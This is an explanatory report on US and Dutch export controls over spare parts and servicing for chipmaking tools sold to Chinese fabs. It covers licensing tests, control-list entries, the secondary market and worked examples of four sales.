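# Controls on the resale of spare parts for chipmaking tools to China, and how they are enforced

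## What are chipmaking spare parts, and who sells them?

A chipmaking spare part is any item that replaces one that has worn out, broken or been used up in a machine at a chip factory, or fab. It may be a rubber seal or a complete laser. Most of the machines come from five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and the governments of those countries restrict which machines Chinese fabs may buy. The machines already in China still need parts, which come from the companies that built the machines, called toolmakers, and from dealers, repairers, other fabs and companies that make copies.

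### What a fab does

A fab makes chips on discs of silicon, called wafers, one layer at a time. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, describes the cycle in its 2025 annual report. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer, and another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive layer called photoresist. A lithography machine, or scanner, then projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist. After baking and developing fix the pattern, an etch tool removes the unwanted material with reactive gases. An ion implanter may fire charged atoms into the silicon to adjust its electrical properties. The fab then strips off the remaining photoresist and starts the next layer. Along the way, inspection and metrology tools look for defects and measure whether each layer lines up with the one beneath. A wafer can take six months to go through hundreds of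 steps.

Lithography sets the limit on how small the features of a chip can be. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only ASML makes, print the finest patterns, and no Chinese fab has been able to buy one. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners print the majority of layers in all chips. The most capable of them, the immersion DUV scanner, holds a thin film of water between lens and wafer, which sharpens the image. By exposing the same layer several times, a fab can push an immersion scanner well beyond what one exposure would allow. Chinese fabs make 7-nanometre chips in this way. (The number is a label for a generation of technology; smaller means newer.)

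*Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives, sets out the core of the American case for restricting chipmaking tools. Advanced chips run AI data centres and modern weapons, and nobody can make them without these tools. Tools account for 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab. Five companies hold 80 to 85% of the world market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A few governments acting together can therefore cut off most of the supply. The United States persuaded the Dutch government to withhold EUV scanners from China in 2019. In October 2022 it broadened its own controls, aiming to stop Chinese production of logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or finer and of comparable memory chips. McGuire worked on such controls at the White House and the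 State Department and argues for tighter ones.

Chipmaking machines last a long time, so a ban on new ones leaves the old ones running. ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

### Why a tool needs constant supply

Chipmaking tools need continual servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of a pending United States bill, describes full-time toolmaker staff who stay at the fab to carry out preventive maintenance, calibrate machines and replace parts. Idle time is expensive, so fab operators try to keep every tool running day and night. The staff supply several kinds of parts and services, some of which are much easier than others to buy elsewhere.

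Consumables are things a tool uses up. For example, the laser in an immersion scanner makes light from a gas mixture containing argon and fluorine. The mixture degrades as the laser fires, so the fab has to replenish it.

Wear parts last longer but deteriorate with every wafer. In a plasma etcher, for example, a ring of silicon or quartz surrounds the wafer to keep the plasma uniform all the way to the wafer's edge. The plasma erodes the ring along with the wafer, and technicians replace the ring before the damage begins to spoil chips.

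Subsystems are complete working units inside a tool. McGuire lists vacuum pumps, radio-frequency generators (which power the plasma), gas-delivery units, optics and precision stages. Specialist firms make many of these, mostly in the United States and Japan, and toolmakers often design machines to accept units from competing suppliers. A fab that loses its usual source of vacuum pumps can therefore look for another supplier, but it has no alternative source for a scanner's lens.

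Chipmaking tools need software as well as physical parts. ASML's control programs use measurements of printed wafers to correct the settings for later exposures. The company says its scanners could not make the smallest features without these programs.

A new part works only if an engineer calibrates the tool after fitting it. A DUV scanner has to keep the wafer and the patterning plate aligned to within a few nanometres while both accelerate rapidly. If changing a component disturbs that alignment, an engineer must measure and reset it. According to ASML's *Financial performance* review for 2025, even a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter at this precision.

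How often a part needs replacing depends largely on how heavily the fab uses the machine, so two fabs with identical scanners can go through parts at quite different rates. ASML attributes some of the growth in its 2025 service sales to certain customers using their lithography tools more heavily.

The people who do this work in China are mostly Chinese, so some of the skill would stay in the country if the toolmakers left. According to ChinaTalk, both ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field engineers locally, and toolmakers commonly use subcontractors too, though ASML may send specialists from the Netherlands for certain jobs. ASML's job advertisement for a *UIR Associate Engineer* in Beijing lists the customer-support branch's duties as installing, qualifying, repairing and maintaining systems at customers' sites, and passing on know-how to the customer.

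Fabs increasingly pay for this support by subscription. Applied Materials earned more than two-thirds of its recurring parts and service revenue from subscriptions in its 2025 financial year. A fab that loses its contract loses access to the supplier's engineers and parts at the same time.

### From laser maker to fab

Supplying a spare part can involve several companies, as the light source of an immersion scanner shows. Its maker is usually Cymer, an American firm that ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. The source generates ultraviolet pulses in a high-pressure chamber, timed to within a few trillionths of a second, and ASML's scanner directs the light through its lenses to the wafer. When the laser is exhausted, at least one ASML engineer has the job of replacing it at the fab, according to ChinaTalk. A government that wants to stop the supply therefore has to consider at least two companies,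 sometimes in two countries. A third may be Beijing RSLaser, which ChinaTalk names as a Chinese source of replacement lasers.

Parts also go back to the toolmaker for repair. ASML has repair centres in South Korea, Taiwan, China, the United States and the Netherlands. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, cites a Chinese report that the Beijing centre is meant to cut transport time and the cost of spares. An ASML representative quoted by Feng in the South China Morning Post called that centre an upgrade of an existing one. Its engineers trace the history of a failed part and decide how to repair it, according to ASML's job advertisement *Lead Engineer Mechatronics*. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives a worldwide reuse rate of 90% for parts returned from the field and from its own factories. Reused parts are therefore a normal part of ASML's own supply chain, before any outside dealer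 is involved.

### The secondary market

The secondary market is the trade in used tools, and in new, used or refurbished parts, by sellers other than the toolmaker. Most of this trade is ordinary business. When fabs upgrade or close, their old machines are still useful to companies making simpler chips for cars or household appliances. Selling a used part is lawful in itself, but a sale may need a licence depending on the part, the buyer and the intended use.

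Toolmakers compete in the used-equipment business themselves. According to Powers (2023), *Revitalization through refurbishment*, ASML buys back older scanners, reconditions the whole machine or its individual parts at sites in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States, and resells them. It handles about 30 systems in a typical year, 20 to 25 of them from its PAS series, whose best-known model, the PAS 5500, dates from the early 1990s. Customers with ageing scanners can also buy refurbished parts. Similarly, Applied Materials' service division sells equipment for the older, smaller 200-millimetre wafers (company note, *Industry Segment Operations*).

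Surplus dealers buy machines that fabs no longer want, then resell them whole or dismantle them and sell the pumps, generators, circuit boards and stages separately. Used machines are worth more when new ones are scarce. In August, 김 (2026) reported in *“신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회* that spending on AI data centres had lengthened delivery times for new tools and that used ones were also running short. The shortage probably raises the price of parts from dismantled machines, because a dealer who breaks up a working tool gives up the chance to sell it whole to another fab.

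Independent repairers fix components and maintain tools but don't act on the toolmaker's behalf. They are most likely to succeed with older equipment. Advanced tools have precision components, proprietary software and process settings that outsiders may struggle to replace, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026).

Chipmaking tools can become harder to maintain as they age, even for their manufacturer. Suppliers stopped supporting some of the electronics in ASML's PAS 5500, and engineers who understood the machine retired. About ten years ago ASML began a programme to keep the model running until at least 2035 by recovering lost documentation, reverse-engineering components and redesigning circuit boards. An outsider with no drawings would take longer, but the programme shows that a determined team can recreate parts for a scanner of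 that generation. It is weak evidence that the same could be done for immersion scanners, whose tolerances are far tighter.

Other vendors sell unauthorised copies of parts. ChinaTalk calls these vendors "rampant" in the industry and explains that they make the parts from leaked designs. It does not say how many such vendors there are or how well their parts perform. A copy may infringe a patent or use a stolen trade secret without breaching any export rule, particularly if a Chinese firm makes it and sells it inside China. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that some of China's older DUV systems are being upgraded through the grey market, meaning channels the toolmaker has not approved.

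The size of this market is uncertain, and toolmakers' own sales figures give only a minimum. ASML sold 38 used lithography systems in 2024, 27 in 2025 (out of 327 systems in total), and 17 in the first half of 2026. Its figures exclude scanners that one fab sells to another through a dealer, and parts such as circuit boards taken from a dismantled etcher.

### How much money is involved

The toolmakers' own parts and service business is easier to measure, and it is growing quickly. ASML (2026) reported €8.19 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines in 2025, a quarter of its total sales, up from €6.49 billion in 2024. Its second-quarter results (ASML, 2026) put this revenue at €5.25 billion for the first half of 2026. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) reports another €3.3 billion for the third quarter, 67.6% more than a year earlier, which takes the total for the first nine months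 of 2026 above that for all of 2025. Applied Materials' service division took in $6.39 billion in the 2025 financial year, and TrendForce puts Tokyo Electron's service revenue at ¥626 billion for the year to March 2026, up 16.3%.

All of these totals include more than parts, and none separates out China. ASML's includes performance upgrades to EUV scanners, which China does not have, and Applied's includes factory software and complete 200-millimetre machines. Service and upgrades for customers worldwide made up 25.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, so ChinaTalk's claim that servicing tools in China brings allied companies as much as 25% of their income cannot be right for ASML. ChinaTalk may have mistaken the worldwide share for the Chinese one. A narrower figure is available for Applied Materials, which had to stop maintaining equipment for some Chinese customers. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg,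 put the lost revenue at $400 million for the 2025 financial year, about 6% of the service division's revenue.

China's stock of foreign machines is large, and much of it is new. According to McGuire's figures, Chinese buyers bought 90 immersion DUV scanners from ASML in 2024, about 70% of the company's worldwide total, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. In 2024, the three big American toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China, ASML more than $11.5 billion, and Tokyo Electron more than $5.5 billion. China still provided about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and of Tokyo Electron's in the year to March 2026, although ASML expects China's share of its revenue to fall to around 20% in 2026.

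Chinese toolmakers are gaining market share from foreign ones. Their tools made up 35% of the equipment installed at Chinese fabs in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Their share by value was lower, at about 23% of sales, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. A rise of ten points in one year suggests that the 35% refers to machines installed during 2025, not to all the machines in the fabs. If so, the foreign share of all installed machines is higher than 65%, and demand for foreign parts will outlast the switch to Chinese tools by many years.

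### The main Chinese fabs

Five names recur in the dispute over parts.

- **SMIC** (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), which Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* calls China's top chipmaker, makes logic chips to order and runs the country's largest 7-nanometre line. Since 2020 it has been on the Entity List, the United States register of organisations to which exports need a licence.
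- **Huawei's affiliates** are a group of fabs that McGuire links to the telecommunications company, among them Jing Peng Hi-Tech and Dongguan Guangmao; he notes that the unlisted ones often stand across the street from fabs already on the list.
- **YMTC** (Yangtze Memory Technologies) makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off, and is on the Entity List.
- **CXMT** (ChangXin Memory Technologies) makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, at sites in Hefei, Beijing and Shanghai, and was not on the list when McGuire testified in November 2025.
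- **Hua Hong** is a Shanghai group known mainly for older generations of chips, but its affiliate Huali was developing a 7-nanometre process by the same date.

Several of these companies run both older and advanced production lines, which often use the same models of tool. A pump or circuit board bought for an older line will frequently fit a tool on an advanced one.

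## Which parts need a licence under United States law?

Under United States law, whether a spare part needs a licence to go to a Chinese fab depends on its origin, the machine it was designed for, the buyer, and the kind of chip the buyer makes. A module designed specifically for an advanced scanner needs a licence whoever in China buys it. An ordinary pump or seal usually needs one only if the buyer is on a government list or runs an advanced production line.

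The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The current provisions on chipmaking come mainly from three rounds of amendment. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) introduced restrictions based on what a buyer makes and limits on the work Americans may do for Chinese fabs. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2023) lengthened the list of controlled tools. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024), which BIS (2025) amended the next month, extended American control over foreign-made equipment and split the list into stricter and milder entries. A later rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but it concerns chips and data centres. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster,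 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no changes to the controls on chipmaking equipment or parts.

An exporter applies four tests in order. The first is whether American law applies to the part. If it does, the exporter may need a licence because of the part's place on the control list, the buyer's identity, or the buyer's intended use. The same tests apply to a dealer in Singapore or Shanghai, because the EAR also cover shipments between foreign countries and transfers within them.

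### Is the part subject to the EAR?

A part is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, or if it was made there, wherever it is now. An American-made pump keeps this status even after a fab in Wuhan buys it and resells it through a dealer to another fab. Whether the sale of such a part needs a licence depends on the remaining tests.

A foreign-made part can come under the EAR because of its American content. For most goods going to China, the threshold is 25% of the item's value, counting only content that would itself need a licence. In December 2024, BIS removed the threshold for two groups of chipmaking equipment: the most advanced tools, when going anywhere in China, and most other listed equipment, when going to certain named fabs. A single American-made chip on a foreign circuit board is now enough to bring this equipment under the EAR, subject to an exemption for allied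 countries.

The third route is the foreign direct product rule, by which the United States claims control over foreign goods produced with its technology. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR when it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or when it comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including test equipment, is itself such a product. The rule applies only to the combinations of item, destination and buyer that BIS has specified. Two of these concern chipmaking equipment. One covers the most advanced tools bound for China, and the other covers a much wider range of tools and parts, but only when a fab marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List is involved.

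Both versions also cover an item that merely contains something made with American technology. BIS found American tools to be so common in chip factories that it presumes every chip was made with at least one. Most electronic subsystems contain a chip, and an exporter who finds even one in a foreign-made part must therefore treat it as a warning sign and determine whether the rule covers the part before shipping it.

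The footnote 5 rule applies only if the part also matches a description in the chipmaking-equipment entries of the control list. It therefore does not cover a foreign-made rubber seal or general-purpose pump, no matter how many American machines helped to make it. An older version of the rule, for companies with a "footnote 1", has no such limit and can cover any item made with the specified technology, as BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) shows. BIS created that footnote for Huawei.

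### Is the part on the control list?

Every entry on the American control list has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Four entries matter most for chipmaking parts.

| ECCN | Machines it covers | Parts named in its heading | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B001 | The most advanced tools, including the most precise immersion DUV scanners | "Specially designed" components and accessories | For every buyer |
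| 3B993 | Tools useful for both advanced and older chips, including slightly less precise immersion scanners | None | Depends on buyer and use |
| 3B994 | Certain ion implanters and measuring tools that support advanced production | None | Depends on buyer and use |
| 3B991 | A broad range of other chipmaking equipment | "Specially designed" parts, components and accessories | Depends on buyer and use |

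BIS classifies a scanner first by the smallest feature it can print. It calculates this by multiplying the wavelength of the light by 0.25 and dividing by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. The two stricter entries apply only if the result is 45 nanometres or less. An immersion scanner uses light of 193 nanometres and has an aperture of about 1.35, which gives 36 nanometres. A lens working in air cannot have an aperture above 1, so a scanner using the same light without water cannot get below 48 nanometres and falls outside both entries.

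The next measure is overlay, or how accurately the machine places a new pattern on top of one it printed earlier. Immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better are in 3B001, and those with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres are in 3B993. Before December 2024 both were in 3B001. BIS moved the less precise scanners, along with certain etching, deposition, annealing and cleaning tools, because they have legitimate uses in making older chips and did not, in its view, warrant a licence requirement for the whole country.

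When the less precise scanners moved from 3B001 to 3B993, components made only for them also left 3B001, the China-wide entry. They did not move to 3B993, because its heading, unlike that of 3B001, does not include components. It is unclear whether 3B991 covers them. Its heading covers equipment "not controlled by" the stricter entries and parts "therefor", which on a strict reading excludes parts for 3B993 machines but on a looser reading includes them. Either way, the components no longer need a licence merely because they are going to China, but whether 3B991 covers them affects later tests that apply only to listed items.

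3B993 lists one group of parts in its own right: anything designed or modified to raise the hourly output of an immersion scanner by more than 1%. This paragraph of 3B993 covers even small speed upgrades above that threshold, but not replacements that restore a scanner to its old speed.

Under 3B001 and 3B991, whether a part shares its machine's controls depends on whether it is "specially designed", a term defined in part 772 of the EAR. The first step of the definition covers items with properties "peculiarly responsible" for a listed item's performance, and any part or component "for use in or with" a listed item. The second step releases many of these, including screws, washers, springs, wire and similar hardware of any shape, and components that a manufacturer developed for general use rather than for a particular machine. It also releases a component that has the same function as, and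 an equivalent form to, one used in a machine already in production, if that machine is either unlisted or listed only for anti-terrorism reasons. Machines in 3B991 are listed only for anti-terrorism reasons, so a 3B991 item does not need a licence just because it is going to China.

This last release matters for parts that older and advanced tools share. If a toolmaker fits the same circuit board to a 3B001 etcher and a 3B991 etcher, the board is not controlled under 3B001, though it may still fall under 3B991. A board shared between a 3B001 scanner and a 3B993 scanner does not qualify for the release, because BIS controls 3B993 machines for reasons of regional stability as well. Applying these rules requires knowing a part's design history, which the toolmaker has on record. A dealer holding a board from a dismantled machine probably does not have those records, and may need to ask BIS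 for a classification.

A part that is subject to the EAR but fits no entry is called EAR99. Many consumables are in this category. For example, 3B991 expressly excludes quartz furnace tubes, furnace liners and most quartz wafer holders for the processing equipment that entry covers. EAR99 parts need a licence only if the buyer or the intended use is restricted.

### Who is buying it?

For most of the Chinese chipmakers on the Entity List, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items such as seals and screws. It applies if the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediary or the final user, so routing an order through an unlisted broker does not remove the requirement.

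Footnote 5 extends this requirement to foreign-made equipment and parts. BIS applies the footnote to companies that it believes support or could support China's production of advanced chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows or has reason to know that such a company is a party to the sale, or that the item will go into equipment the company has ordered. BIS considers applications case by case if a foreign-made item that needs no licence would do the same job.

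Without exemptions, the two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment would cover much of what ASML and Tokyo Electron sell. BIS therefore exempted 33 countries that belong to international export-control arrangements and have the legal power to control such equipment themselves. They include the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and Britain, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. For the most advanced tools, the exemption applies to goods shipped from an exempt country by a company without a Chinese parent. Other countries can gain the same exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

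For sales to footnote 5 fabs, the exemption depends on where the goods are shipped from and where the seller is headquartered. A seller shipping from an exempt country needs an American licence only if its ultimate parent is Chinese and the item is in 3B993. Shipments from South Korea, which BIS places in a wider group of close partners, need a licence only for 3B993 items that Korea does not control equivalently. A company shipping from Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan needs a licence only for 3B993 items if it is headquartered in one of the 33 countries. Any other company shipping from those three places needs one for nearly all listed chipmaking equipment and parts. The headquarters test also applies to goods already inside China.

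Since the heading of 3B993 lists no parts, a seller based in an exempt country will rarely need an American licence for a foreign-made spare. American companies do not benefit, because the United States is not one of the 33 exempt countries. An American company's Malaysian factory needs a licence to send a 3B991 part to a footnote 5 fab, while a Japanese rival's Malaysian factory does not. The exemption also does not cover American-made parts, which remain subject to the ordinary Entity List requirement even when they are shipped from Rotterdam.

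BIS has made one listed company eligible for an exception called Restricted Fabrication Facility, which lets it receive older equipment without individual licences as long as it does not make advanced chips. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping and confirm every year that the equipment is not producing advanced chips. The exception does not cover repair or maintenance of the fab's 3B993 and 3B994 machines, or of its most advanced 3B001 machines.

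A listing currently covers only the companies that BIS names. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending listings to affiliates at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, during a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but on that day BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. Also on 9 November, China extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities by two months. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), this followed an agreement in trade talks between the two countries.

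The affiliates rule is therefore only suspended, and it will return in January unless BIS acts again. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed chipmaker can buy EAR99 parts for an older production line without a licence. Parts for the subsidiary's advanced lines still need a licence under the fourth test.

### What will the buyer use it for?

Many Chinese fabs are not on the Entity List. For these, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for "any items subject to the EAR" that the seller knows will be used to develop or produce chips at an advanced facility. No part is too simple to count. A facility is advanced if it makes any of the following:

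- logic chips with three-dimensional transistors, or at 16/14 nanometres or less;
- NAND memory with 128 or more layers;
- DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so a company can run an advanced line in one building and still buy EAR99 parts without a licence for an older line next door. If the buildings are physically connected so that production can run across them, BIS treats both as advanced unless the exporter can show otherwise. Moving a pump from the older building to the advanced one later is a change of use that needs its own licence, but the fab's operator may be the only party that knows about the move.

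A seller that cannot find out what a fab makes needs a licence for items in the chipmaking-equipment, materials, software and technology groups of the list's electronics category, including 3B991 parts. It does not need one for an EAR99 pump, so uncertainty restricts sales of specialised parts much more than ordinary ones. However, a seller may not ignore warning signs in order to stay uncertain.

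The end-use rule excludes footnote 5 fabs on the grounds that their listing already imposes a licence requirement. The exclusion also protects the exemption for the 33 countries. Without the exclusion, a Japanese part that needs no licence under the footnote 5 rule could need one under the end-use rule, as an item subject to the EAR going to an advanced fab.

A separate paragraph covers supplies to Chinese toolmakers. A seller needs a licence for any item on the control list, including one listed only for anti-terrorism reasons, if the item will be used in China to develop or produce chipmaking equipment or listed components. This applies to Chinese firms that copy specially designed spare parts as well as those that build whole machines. It also applies to indirect supply, such as an American valve that a Malaysian factory builds into a gas unit for a Chinese toolmaker. But the paragraph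 does not cover EAR99 items, so an unlisted Chinese toolmaker can still buy those.

Chinese factories that make less sensitive parts at the direction of American or allied companies have temporary relief from the licence requirement. BIS created this relief in 2023 to give toolmakers time to find suppliers elsewhere, and in 2024 extended it to 31 December 2026.

BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications under the end-use rule if the buyer is Chinese-owned. It applies a presumption of approval if the buyer is in China but has its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country, and no Chinese company holds a majority stake.

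### Servicing, and parts already in China

The EAR mainly control goods, software and technology, not an engineer's labour. In 2022 BIS partly closed this gap by restricting "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, they need a licence to ship, help to ship or service even an item not subject to the EAR if they know it is for producing chips at an advanced Chinese facility. For example, an American working for a Chinese repair firm would need a licence to fit a Japanese part at such a facility.

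BIS narrowed the restriction in 2023. Individual Americans may now do this work for companies headquartered in the United States or a closely allied country, as long as no Chinese company has majority ownership of the employer. BIS said it did not want to unduly undermine their ability to work for such firms. The restriction still binds American companies. It has little effect on foreign toolmakers' field staff in China, most of whom are Chinese.

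Software also gives BIS some control over machines that are already installed. BIS gives a software key the same classification as the program it unlocks or renews. If a fab is added to the Entity List after buying a tool, the supplier may need a licence to renew the software key, even if the fab has used the program for years.

An unlawfully exported part remains a legal risk for everyone who handles it afterwards. General Prohibition 10, in section 736.2 of the EAR, forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, store, use, transport or "otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. For example, a repairer who knows that an etcher reached a fab without the licence it needed may not service the etcher, even if the replacement valve needs no licence.

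The rules are weakest where they depend on knowledge, because a repairer rarely sees the original export papers. Under warning signs that BIS added in 2024, a supplier must look further if it is asked to service a machine whose licence history is uncertain, or one that a third party has altered for more advanced work. The same applies if a new customer shares technical leaders with a listed company, or orders an item designed for a former customer that is now listed. It is also suspicious if a distributor with no factory orders equipment that the supplier would normally install.

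Resale inside China can require a licence. The EAR treat "a change in end use or end user" within one country as a transfer, subject to the same tests as an export. Moving a tool from a warehouse to the fab it was always meant for is not a transfer. In comments on the 2022 rule, one respondent warned that Chinese foundries could resell machines or whole production lines to makers of military products, and doubted that the United States could control equipment after it had arrived. BIS replied that such transfers already needed authorisation. It added that exporters usually keep staff at the site, and that some licences require a Chinese import certificate, which helps officials trace diversion. Neither safeguard does much to control parts such as seals, which may enter China without a licence and can be fitted without an engineer from the toolmaker.

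### Four sales

The table shows how the tests apply to four parts and four kinds of Chinese buyer. The results assume that the seller knows what the buyer makes, that the radio-frequency generator contains a chip and little American content, and that the pump falls under none of the separate list entries for specialised pumps.

| Part and seller | Older fab, unlisted | Advanced fab, unlisted | Footnote 5 fab | Toolmaker, unlisted |
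|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage module for a 3B001 scanner, shipped from the United States | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| American-made general-purpose vacuum pump, shipped from the United States | None | Licence | Licence | None |
| Foreign-made generator for a 3B991 etcher, sold from Singapore by a local dealer | None | None | Licence | None |
| American-made EAR99 seal kit, already in China | None | Licence | Licence | None |

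The stage module is the only one of the four that needs a licence for any buyer in China. It is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, and it falls under 3B001 because of its purpose. The licence table in that entry refers to paragraphs describing machines, but the natural reading is that a component has the same licence requirement as the machine it serves. If the module fitted only a 3B993 scanner, the country-wide requirement would not apply, and the need for a licence would depend on the buyer and the use. If a Dutch company shipped a Dutch-made module from the Netherlands, the Dutch government would normally make the licensing decision.

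Whether the vacuum pump needs a licence depends on the buyer and what it makes. The manufacturer developed the pump for general use, so it is not "specially designed" for any chipmaking tool. An older, unlisted fab can buy it without a licence, and so can an unlisted toolmaker, since the rule on Chinese toolmaking does not cover EAR99 items such as this pump. The pump needs a licence if it is going to a listed company or an advanced production line.

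Whether the generator needs a licence depends on the seller as well as the buyer. It is subject to the EAR only because the buyer is a footnote 5 fab, the generator is a specially designed part in 3B991, and the chip inside links it to American technology. A sale to an unlisted advanced fab would need no licence, because the end-use rule covers only items already subject to the EAR. A company headquartered in Japan could sell the generator from Singapore without an American licence, even to the footnote 5 fab. A generator developed for general industrial use would also need no licence, because it would not fit any chipmaking entry.

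In the last case, a Chinese trading company lawfully imported the seal kit for an unlisted fab making older chips and now wants to sell it to a listed one. The kit is still in China and its classification has not changed, so the sale needs a licence only because the new buyer is listed. An identical kit made in South Korea would ordinarily not need one, because the footnote 5 rule does not cover foreign-made seals that match no chipmaking entry.

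## How do Dutch, Japanese and other rules treat parts and servicing?

Dutch law requires a licence to export parts specially designed for a listed chipmaking machine, whoever the buyer is, but few other parts need one. It has no equivalent of the American rule that covers everything bound for an advanced fab. Germany and Japan also control parts mainly through lists of machines. So while an American company needs a licence to sell a general-purpose vacuum pump to an advanced Chinese fab, a European or Japanese company can usually ship its own pump there from its home country without one.

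### The Dutch rule

Since 1 September 2023, the Dutch *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) has required a licence from the trade minister to export listed equipment from the Netherlands. Chinese fabs had already received many scanners by then, but the rule also applies to parts for those machines.

An exporter first checks whether the machine is on the list. For scanners, the Dutch government uses the same resolution formula and two overlay bands as BIS. Machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better have needed a licence since 2023. An amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), added those between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres from 7 September 2024. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) identifies the first group as starting with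 the NXT:2000i and the second as the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML called the amendment a technical change because, under the American exemption for allied countries, the company would now apply to the Dutch government for these licences instead of the American one. Scanners that work without water are not on the list.

Exporters must next decide whether the part is "specially designed" for the listed machine. A few days after the 2024 amendment, amid confusion over whether new limits on servicing were coming, the Dutch foreign ministry said the licence requirement already covered servicing, including "parts, software and technology developed specially for this equipment" (Taipei Times, 2024). EU law, which supplies the definitions for the Dutch rule, has no equivalent of the detailed American test for "specially designed", so exporters have less guidance on borderline parts.

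The Dutch list is stricter than the American one for some parts. The Dutch heading includes specially designed parts for both groups of scanner, whereas the American China-wide requirement no longer covers parts made only for the less precise group. An exporter therefore needs a licence to ship a module that fits only a 1980i from the Netherlands to any Chinese fab, but can ship it from the United States without one if the buyer is unlisted and makes only older chips. The Dutch entry for inspection and metrology machines does not mention parts, so it probably does not cover spares for those machines.

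The exporter applies to Dutch Customs for a licence, naming the recipient, the final user and the destination. Customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of intended use. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can revoke it for reasons of foreign or security policy.

The rule covers specially designed parts, as well as software and technology for using a listed scanner, but not an engineer's labour. EU law counts maintenance and repair as use, so sending a repair procedure from ASML's headquarters to Shanghai can need a licence. A local engineer doesn't need a licence to fit a part that is already in China by following instructions that are already there, because this involves no export.

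A Dutch licence does not remove American restrictions on American-made parts. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said ASML could service a limited number of restricted systems in China, "but not with U.S. content" (Tom's Hardware, *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*).

The Dutch rules cover upgrades in a separate entry. Since 1 April 2025, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) has required a licence to export equipment designed or modified to raise an immersion scanner's hourly output by at least 1%. Like the almost identical American entry, the Dutch one excludes ordinary replacements, though these may still need a licence as specially designed parts.

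### What the Dutch government has allowed and refused

Dutch ministers say that a licence requirement is not a ban. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the government would probably not renew some of ASML's licences to service machines and replace parts in China. Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch govt to stop ASML from maintaining lithography gear*, which relayed the report, said the licences were mostly for advanced DUV machines and would expire at the end of the year. When a member of parliament asked whether this was true, the trade minister, Reinette Klever, neither confirmed nor denied it, but said that officials assess each application by the nature of the goods, the stated use and the user (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*, 2024).

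It is unclear whether the government renewed those licences. The ministry publishes the licences it grants but does not discuss refusals or individual companies. In November 2025 it confirmed to NOS (2025), the Dutch public broadcaster, that exports for servicing listed machines still needed a licence and that it was still judging applications case by case. It would not say whether new rules on servicing were coming.

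The refusals on record concern whole machines. On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners, affecting a small number of Chinese customers. The Taipei Times reported that ASML had also told customers in China not to expect licences for its most advanced DUV machines after that date. Neither case shows how the government treats parts for machines that Chinese fabs already own.

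The overall licence figures provide little information about parts. The ministry told NOS that it granted 740 licences between October 2020 and October 2025 for goods with both civilian and military uses. That total covers every industry, and the ministry counts Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan together with China.

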